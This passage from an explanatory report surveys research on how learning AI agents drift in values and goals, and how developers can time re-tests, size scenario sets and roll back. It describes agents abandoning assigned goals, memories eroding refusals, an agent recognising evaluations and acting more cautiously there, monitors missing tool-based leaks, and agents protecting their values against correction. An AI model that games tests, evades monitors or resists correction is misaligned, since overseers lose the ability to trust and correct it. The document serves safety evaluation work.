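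Both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning didn't fall during fine-tuning, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the change in stance. But part of the early jump may come from the models learning to answer questions rather than from a change in values. The starting models had learned only to continue text, so they couldn't express a stance clearly at first.

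Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on the usual datasets changes values little or not at all, but "usually less than fine-tuning" would be a more accurate summary. In their own results, training on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, raised the probability of supportive replies about climate change by 0.20 under one method and 0.27 under another, compared with 0.15 for fine-tuning on Alpaca. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13.

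The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style, so they provide little training signal for changing the model's stance. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer the supporting ones. For immigration, the drift magnitude for support was 0.53 with direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on the pairs. It was zero with proximal policy optimisation, which penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. Preference training can therefore change values a great deal if the paired answers clearly differ in values and the training method allows large changes.

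A system that trains on its own output can also become less safe without seeing harmful examples. Shao, Ren and colleagues (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025) studied models that invent coding problems and learn by solving them. They ran this training for 200 steps and tested two models on harmful requests every 10 steps. The share of safe responses fell gradually. Extra safety training after such a run raised one model's share from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before the self-training. Neither this team nor Bhatia and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity, so their results can't show whether the representations of the test questions changed as well.

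### When only the context changes

It is easier to test whether an agent keeps to a goal from its prompt than whether it keeps a value from its training, because the experimenter knows exactly what the goal was. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt might tell an agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Emails and news articles then argued for profit, without ever ordering the agent to change its goal. The main score compares φ, the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks that fit its goal, in runs with and without this pressure:

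goal drift = max(φ_without − φ_with, 0).

If an agent invests 80 per cent in suitable stocks without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2. Because the formula turns negative differences into zero, chance alone can produce a positive average. If the pairs of runs differed by 0.1, half in one direction and half in the other, the average score would be 0.05 without any real drift. Interpreting a small score therefore requires comparing it with scores from repeated runs without pressure.

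The measured drift was much larger than that. Agents whose goal was profit scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the messages favoured lower emissions. Agents whose goal was lower emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37 when the messages favoured profit. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its own goal and completely ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every case.

In a harder test, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to lowering emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens. In 240 runs, it never bought too few of the right stocks, and it sold slightly too few of the old ones only in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Across the models, failing to sell the old stocks was a bigger problem than buying the wrong ones, so a test that measured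 only purchases would have missed much of the drift.

At the end, Arike and colleagues also asked the agents what their goal was. Models with higher drift scores more often named the wrong goal or a mixture of the right and wrong goals, so in this study the self-reports broadly matched the actions.

The length of the context doesn't explain most of this drift. When the experimenters replaced the profit-seeking phase with one token repeated to the same length, the scores were much lower in nearly every case. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless text, the scores rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour they find in the context, but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

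Later models resist the pressure much better, but many of them drift when given the history of a model that has already drifted. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others. Over 30 quarters, these models kept to the goal of profit with only minor fluctuations. The experimenters then gave them the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue it for 10 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

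All the models in this test continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different history might change the ranking. Some of the apparent drift was probably confusion about the instructions, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

Following the system prompt in a simple test did not reliably predict resistance to inherited drift. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, but it readily inherited drift. Menon and colleagues also found transcripts in which a model detected that it might be in an evaluation. A value test should therefore include several kinds of pressure and look as much like ordinary use as possible.

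They also tried a simulated emergency department, where most models recovered well from an inherited history. The agents' assigned goal was to put insured patients first, while reports of deaths pushed them to put the sickest first. An agent that ignored the deaths and kept to its goal got a drift score of zero, the best possible. The score measures how closely an agent keeps to its goal, so a developer who cares about patients would need a separate test of whether the agent objects to that goal.

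Both studies of goal drift recorded only behaviour, and the changes they found would end with the context.

### When an agent stores what it has learned

Memory can carry such changes into later sessions. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work on a set of software problems for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. They then tested it on requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The remaining quarter of requests led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so the drop in refusals overstates the rise in harm.

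The experiment compares the strategies only against an empty memory, so any long text about coding might have reduced refusals too. How the agent used its memories certainly mattered, since refusals rose to 66.9 per cent when the prompt told it to treat the memories as references and make its own decision.

Change through memory can be sudden. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had an agent handle 100 rounds of customer service and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe responses jumped, so testing only at rounds 10 and 50 would have given no warning. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. With only ten queries, each response changes the result by 10 percentage points, so the size of the jump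 is uncertain.

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. A first series of ordinary tasks rewarded habits such as gathering all the available information. Later tasks tested whether the assistant applied these habits where they would do harm, for example by revealing private records to someone who didn't need them. The study compared each assistant with a copy that couldn't change itself.

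To compare the assistants that had changed themselves with the copies, the experimenters searched for safety tests that the changed assistant failed and the copy passed. Among all the candidate tests from that search, the changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32 per cent) and the copies failed 833 (24 per cent). This gap of 8 percentage points may be too large, since the search kept revising tests to make the changed assistants fail. It is still a better estimate than the gap in the 720 tests finally selected, where the changed assistants failed 316 and the copies failed none, largely because of how the tests were chosen. In those 720 tests, the changed assistants also completed more tasks (47.2 per cent compared with 35.7), so a developer who tracked only completed tasks would have seen an improvement.

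Failures were most common after changes to tools. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. An assistant that plans nothing harmful can still leak data by using such a tool. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and it caught 90.0 per cent of the harmful outputs after changes to instructions but only 54.8 per cent after changes to tools. Recordings of the model's activity could also miss these failures, because the fault lies in the tool's code. Das and colleagues did not make such recordings, and the written reasoning they monitored is part of the model's output, not a measurement of its internal state.

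Compaction can also change an agent's choices. If the summary leaves out a rule, such as asking before deleting files, the agent may break it even though nobody has changed the weights or the original instruction. The experimenter can check for this by giving the same scenario to two copies of the agent, one from just before the summary and one from just after.

### Recording activity and choices together

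The studies of lasting change and goal drift rarely measured both things that the four combinations require.

| Work | What could change | What the experimenters recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Weights | Written replies |
| *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* | Weights | Written replies and internal activity |
| Arike and colleagues | Context | Trades and stated goals |
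| Menon and colleagues | Context | Trades and the order of patients |
| Shao and colleagues | Weights, memory, tools and workflow | Replies and actions |
| Das and colleagues | Instructions, memory and tools | Actions and written reasoning |

The one work in the table that recorded internal activity measures how far it moves along a direction v associated with a trait, such as self-interest:

reading = 1,000 × average of ((h_later − h_original) · v) / typical length of h_original.

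The average covers 115 test prompts, and v has length 1. If the vectors have a typical length of 50 and move an average of 0.6 along v, the reading is 12. Dividing by the typical length makes it easier to compare models whose vectors differ in length.

A second measurement is useful because written replies can hide much of a change. At the highest level of fine-tuning, Qwen's self-interest score changed by 42.9 points when the model answered directly, but by only 12.1 points when it reasoned first. At the 75 per cent level, the changes were 30.4 and 1.2 points, so an experimenter who tested only with reasoning on would have missed a large change that users would encounter with reasoning off. The value test should therefore cover every setting in which people will use the system.

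To learn whether the internal reading predicts changes in choices, the experimenter has to compare the two across many checkpoints or many separately trained models. Within one run, a high correlation can be misleading, because any two quantities that rise steadily will be highly correlated. If the reading goes 1, 2, 3, 4 and the share of refunds goes 10, 20, 30, 40 per cent, the correlation is perfect even if the two are unrelated. Two stricter tests are correlating the changes between neighbouring checkpoints and predicting the choices in a run that was not used to find v.

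Movement along v may predict the change in choices well without causing it. To test for causation, the experimenter can take the later checkpoint, shift its activity back along v to the earlier level, much as activation capping did with the Assistant Axis, and repeat the scenarios. If this restores the old choices and equally large shifts in random directions don't, the movement along v probably contributed to the change. If the old choices don't return, the cause may lie in another direction, in the later layers or, for an agent, in its notes and tools.

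## Deciding how long a check of values stays valid

A system that passes a test of its choices today may fail the same test after another month of learning. The developer has to decide when to repeat the test and what to do if the result changes. Repeating it often isn't enough, because if the developer uses the same test to guide every correction, the only faults left may be those it can't detect.

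### How correction can leave hidden faults

In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal described how developers modify a system many times and, after each modification, correct the faults their tests reveal. They argued that if the tests are imperfect and never change, this process tends to leave the misalignment that the tests miss. Misalignment here means the system pursues something its developers don't intend.

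Suppose, for illustration, that each modification has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a fault, the tests detect 90 per cent of faults, and developers fully repair every fault they detect. Each modification then has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaving an undetected fault. The chance of at least one such fault is 39 per cent after 100 modifications and 92 per cent after 500. These figures assume that a fault missed once is missed by every later test. If each later test had a new 90 per cent chance of detecting it, few faults would last long.

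Some repairs may also leave the fault in place. If one in five repairs only teaches the system to behave well on the test, the chance of a hidden fault rises to 1.4 per cent per modification, or 76 per cent over 100 modifications. This assumes that it is sometimes easier to train the system to pass the test than to remove the fault.

Gradual change needs a different model. Suppose two numbers describe a system's values, and the tests measure only one of them. Every modification moves each number by 0.1, up or down at random, and the developers then return the measured one to zero. If nothing pulls the unmeasured number back, after 100 modifications it is typically about 1 away from where it began, since √100 × 0.1 = 1. If a tenth of the accumulated distance disappeared at each step, the typical distance would level off at about 0.23.

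In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated a population of models that each held a set of beliefs. Each belief had a true value (how good its effects are) and a signal (how good it looks on a test). Models with higher test scores left more copies in the next generation. Eicher called a belief deceptive if its effects were harmful but it looked good. The share of deceptive beliefs rose from a quarter at the start to 34.7 per cent when value and signal were unrelated, but there were none when the two matched perfectly. The simulation assumes that only the test score affects which models survive, so harmful beliefs that look good spread along with the helpful ones.

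In another version, a cluster of deceptive beliefs made up 10 per cent of the starting pool, and 31.8 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. The true rise was probably smaller, because the final figure includes every harmful belief that looks good, even those from the neutral and benign clusters.

Selection by score doesn't always have this effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines η(s) as the probability of misalignment at score s. Choosing the highest scorers increases misalignment if η rises with the score, but has no effect on it if η is the same at every score. In the paper's experiments, η varied by less than 10 percentage points for most combinations of method and model, and training without selection changed alignment about as much or more. The paper attributes most of the effect to a shift in the training data. This weakens the case for selection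 as the main cause, but modifications can still change values in other ways. A developer can estimate η beforehand by having people inspect samples with high and low scores.

### Reasons the argument may fail

Most modifications may have nothing to do with values, in which case 5 per cent is far too high. Teaching a model about a new software library needn't change which requests it refuses, and Bhatia and colleagues found that preference pairs differing mainly in style usually changed a model's stances little. But Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* quotes a finding that even fine-tuning on benign, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training.

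A change to how an agent organises its work can have the same effect. Shao and colleagues used an automatic search to improve an agent's workflow for coding problems. The resulting workflow looks innocuous: the agent makes three separate attempts and combines them. Yet its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. When combining the attempts, the agent sometimes chose a more detailed solution that was also more harmful.

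Developers can also renew their tests. Suppose they do so after every ten modifications, and each new set reveals half of the hidden faults. The expected number of hidden faults never exceeds 0.1 in the example with perfect repairs. With fixed tests, it reaches 0.5 after 100 modifications and 2.5 after 500.

The new tests have to be better at finding harm. In Eicher's simulation, renewing only the questions slightly lowered the population's true value. Improving the match between signal and value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. Combining both measures with random variation between generations reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and left test scores about the same. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so not all three may be needed.

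An agent that plans ahead might also protect its central values, because a future version of itself with different goals would be less likely to achieve its present ones. In the two-number model, this protection would pull the unmeasured number back. However, an agent with several goals may protect only the most central one, and its understanding of a goal can change while the goal's name stays the same. If its values were wrong from the start, the same tendency would make it resist correction.

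It is uncertain whether current networks have well-protected values. Chan cites work suggesting that fine-tuning often adds only a shallow "wrapper" around existing abilities, so the core of a network may be harder to change. But Chan also describes how Jack Morris trained the chat model GPT-OSS-20b on a small collection of web text and turned it back into something like a plain text predictor, so its behaviour as an assistant was evidently not well protected.

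Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal give a serious warning about fixed tests, but they don't show that every system will drift into misalignment. A developer can check for hidden faults by keeping an audit set, a separate set of scenarios whose results never guide a correction or the choice of a checkpoint. If results on the regular tests stay good while those on the audit set get worse, the corrections are probably leaving faults that the regular tests miss. Once the developer uses an audit scenario to make a repair, that scenario belongs with the regular tests, and the audit set needs a new one to replace it.

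### Three routes to changed goals

Continual learning means a system keeps learning from new experience, including while people are using it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 analysis, describes three ways this could change a language-model agent's goals.

One reason a check of values can go out of date is that developers lose control over what the agent learns from. Before release, they can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but in use the agent learns from whatever job it has, and that job may reward the wrong things. The analysis compares this with people who become less honest about their time because they bill by the hour. It also mentions an experiment that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI.

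An agent's values can also change through value systematisation, in which it comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, an agent that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these goals conflict. It might put one goal above the others, then save that conclusion and apply it in later sessions. Unfamiliar situations and changes in how the agent understands the world could also prompt it to reconsider its values. The resulting values may be better, but they're hard to predict.

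Values could also spread between copies of an agent through shared memory or shared weight updates. An agent that values influencing future copies has a reason to pass that value on, which may make it spread more readily than other values. Readable notes are easier for people to inspect than changed weights, but also easier for an agent to copy.

These arguments are mostly based on what seems plausible, and according to the analysis, researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals. But the routes suggest different tests. Learning from a badly designed job may change an agent's choices gradually, so regular testing has a good chance of catching the change. A new conclusion about its goals could change its choices in a single session, so developers should test an agent as soon as its notes show it ranking or reinterpreting its instructions. To catch a value that spreads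 between copies, developers need to test several copies and the shared memory, because the one copy they usually test may not have received the value yet.

### Why a test of a snapshot expires

An evaluation before release normally tests a fixed set of weights. If those weights are deployed unchanged, the result describes the system people use, at least under the tested conditions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains what changes when the system learns from its users. Suppose a coding assistant refuses a request to exploit a software vulnerability, and the user replies, often truthfully, that the work is a legitimate security test. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may learn that it should usually comply when a user objects to a refusal. Over thousands of conversations, its refusals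 could weaken without anyone attacking it, and the original evaluation would no longer describe the assistant in use.

Stored memory causes a related problem even when the weights stay fixed. Evaluators can fill an agent's memory with invented notes, but they would struggle to imitate months of events in which one decision led to the next. As *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out, the difficulty depends on how much the updates can change the system and whether people can read them. If an agent may keep only two pages of readable notes, evaluators can test many possible versions of those pages, but they can't do the same for weights that may change without limit.

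Chan notes that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually, and that a system may adapt to tests it meets repeatedly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a system could learn to recognise the style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously there than in ordinary use. Testing a disposable copy, as with the probe set, prevents the system itself from learning from the test. Developers could still choose updates because those updates pass the test, so they also need the audit set.

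The EU's AI Act deals with part of this problem. A high-risk system that has been through an official assessment needs another after a "substantial modification", according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. For systems that continue to learn, the full clause in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation. To use this exemption, a provider has to anticipate what the system may learn, which is much easier for a narrow skill than for a general assistant.

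The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires reviews both after certain events and at fixed intervals. The law firm Kennedys reports that providers should run lighter evaluations at trigger points and reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. CSET also lists monitoring after release and incident reporting among the commitments. A year is a long time for a system that learns every day, but the same approach works with shorter intervals.

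### Setting the interval

The recheck interval should come from the measured drift rate. The experimenter uses pilot runs to find the largest squared distance, D², that the representations moved while the system's choices stayed within an agreed margin. If s is the squared distance covered in one checkpoint interval, with the test-retest floor subtracted, the longest acceptable lag is

random walk: ℓ = D² / s,

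steady movement in one direction: ℓ = D / √s.

With D² = 0.40 and s = 0.04, the limit is ten checkpoints for a random walk and about three for steady movement. An experimenter who can't tell which applies should use three.

This calculation can miss a change in values that barely moves the recorded layers, so the developer also needs an interval based on the system's choices. Suppose the refusal rate on borderline requests falls by 0.2 percentage points a week, with an upper confidence limit of 0.3, and the developer can accept a total fall of 3 points. At the upper limit, the rate would fall 3 points in ten weeks, so testing every five weeks leaves time to confirm a problem before the fall exceeds the accepted total. The developer should use the shorter of the two intervals and recalculate it when the system's work or learning rate changes.

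An average rate can't predict a sudden change, like the one at round 60 in Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, so the calculated interval is only the longest time to wait between checks. Every weight update, memory change, new tool or new workflow should also prompt a recheck.

A full test after each note would be impractical for an agent that writes hundreds of notes a day. The developer can instead hold back the notes and weight updates, add them to a copy of the system once a day, give the copy a short test, and release the batch if the copy passes. The developer then runs the full test at the calculated interval. With this method, the agent can't use what it learns in one session in other sessions until the next day.

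The short test can include frozen probes, which take little computation, and a few dozen scenarios. Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a choice stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A self-driving car, for example, should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. The check still works after the laws change because it compares two answers with each other, so it doesn't require a correct answer. For the refund model, the irrelevant detail could be the customer's name. But a model that became equally careless with every customer would still pass. Chan regards these methods as promising but untested in continual learning, and probably not sufficient.

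The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes examining the internal mechanisms behind refusal. If researchers knew the 50 features that produce it, they could check those features after every batch of updates and might see them weaken before behaviour changed. No mature method for this exists yet.

### How many scenarios to use

A short test can easily miss a rare violation. If a system breaks a rule in 1 per cent of cases, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent scenarios is 0.99ⁿ:

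100 scenarios: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

300 scenarios: 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Finding no violations in 100 scenarios is weak evidence. The number of scenarios needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one violation is about 3 divided by the violation rate, or 300 at a rate of 1 per cent and 3,000 at 0.1 per cent. Rewordings of one scenario don't count as additional scenarios.

Detecting an increase takes more scenarios. If the rate was 1 per cent at the last check and is now 2 per cent, an ordinary comparison needs about 2,300 at each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference.

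The number of scenarios and the interval together determine how long a change goes unnoticed. If a change starts at a random time between tests that are T weeks apart, and each test has a probability q of detecting it, the average delay is

T/2 + T(1 − q)/q.

Suppose a system that previously committed no violations starts committing them in 1 per cent of cases. Testing 400 scenarios every four weeks detects the change after about 2.1 weeks on average, while testing 100 fresh scenarios every week detects it after about 1.1 weeks. Spreading the same number of scenarios over more tests shortens the delay, even though each test is more likely to miss the change.

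### Limiting false alarms

More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If a weekly test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93,

with 2.6 expected. A team that halts the system each time will lose a good deal of work, and may eventually start to ignore the alarms. Requiring a second positive result on fresh scenarios reduces the yearly probability to about 12 per cent, if the two tests are independent. The disadvantage is that a real but small change may pass the second test.

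Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, treat each comparison as a bet that the system has changed. The test starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, both the original and the current model respond, and a scorer gives their responses the scores b and b′, for instance for toxicity. The wealth is then multiplied by

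(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where φ is a small network trained on earlier scores to tell the models apart, and ε is the amount of change the developer will accept. If the models differ by more than ε, φ can learn to make winning bets and the wealth tends to grow. If they don't, its expected value never exceeds 1. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. Without a change larger than ε, the probability of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anybody looks. If each batch of prompts multiplied the wealth by 1.2, for example, the alarm would come after 17 batches.

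Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and compared ten altered checkpoints of each with the original. Using up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered Llama checkpoints almost 80 per cent of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. False alarms stayed below 5 per cent.

During a long run, the test's wealth can shrink while the system is stable, so a later change may take longer to trigger the alarm. The developer can start a new test at intervals, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. The test also detects only that scores have changed, so somebody still has to find out whether the system became better or worse.

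### What to do after a check

A full test like the refund model's uses 3,000 replies, so running it weekly means generating and judging 156,000 replies a year. The developer should choose the next step based on which results changed.

If the representations have moved but the probes and choices are stable, the developer should record the movement and continue rather than try to prevent it, because a penalty on movement can make new tasks harder to learn and activation capping can alter ordinary replies. If a frozen probe fails but a refitted one works, realignment may be enough to restore the monitor.

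A confirmed change in choices is more serious, and returning to an earlier checkpoint is usually safer than patching the current system. Shao and colleagues gave models memories in which a bad shortcut had earned good feedback, and an average of 71.8 per cent of the models' responses were unsafe. Telling the models to treat the memories only as references reduced this to 51.4 per cent, but without the memories no responses were unsafe. In a workflow that combined three attempts, a safety instruction raised refusals from 5.6 to 13.1 per cent, still far below the original 36.3 per cent.

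Returning an agent to an earlier version means restoring its memory, tools and workflow as well as its weights. If the fault lies in one readable note, deleting that note and repeating the test may be enough. Before restoring a checkpoint, the developer should test it on the scenarios that revealed the problem, because the older test may have missed the same fault in it. Repeating the training afterwards would probably bring the problem back, so the developer also has to find out which update or memory caused it.

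The recheck interval also limits how much learning restoring an earlier checkpoint can lose. If a full test runs every five weeks, going back to the last checkpoint that passed discards up to five weeks of learning, or more if an earlier test missed the change. Frequent checkpoints reduce this loss but take up more storage.

| Result of the check | What to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Representations moved, probes and choices stable | Record it and continue | Storage and a routine probe run; untested values may still have changed |
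| Frozen probe fails, refitted probe works, choices stable | Realign the probe, reset its threshold and retest | Paired recordings and labelled examples; the monitor is unreliable until the retest |
| Refitted probe also fails, choices stable | Withdraw the monitor, look for the concept in other layers and test choices more often | New labels and more scenarios; the system runs without this monitor |
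| Choices seem to have changed, not yet confirmed | Pause updates and memory writes, then repeat the test with fresh scenarios | A delay in learning and a second full test |
| Choices changed, confirmed | Stop the system and return to an earlier checkpoint that passes the new scenarios | Interrupted service and the loss of everything learned since; actions already taken outside the system remain |
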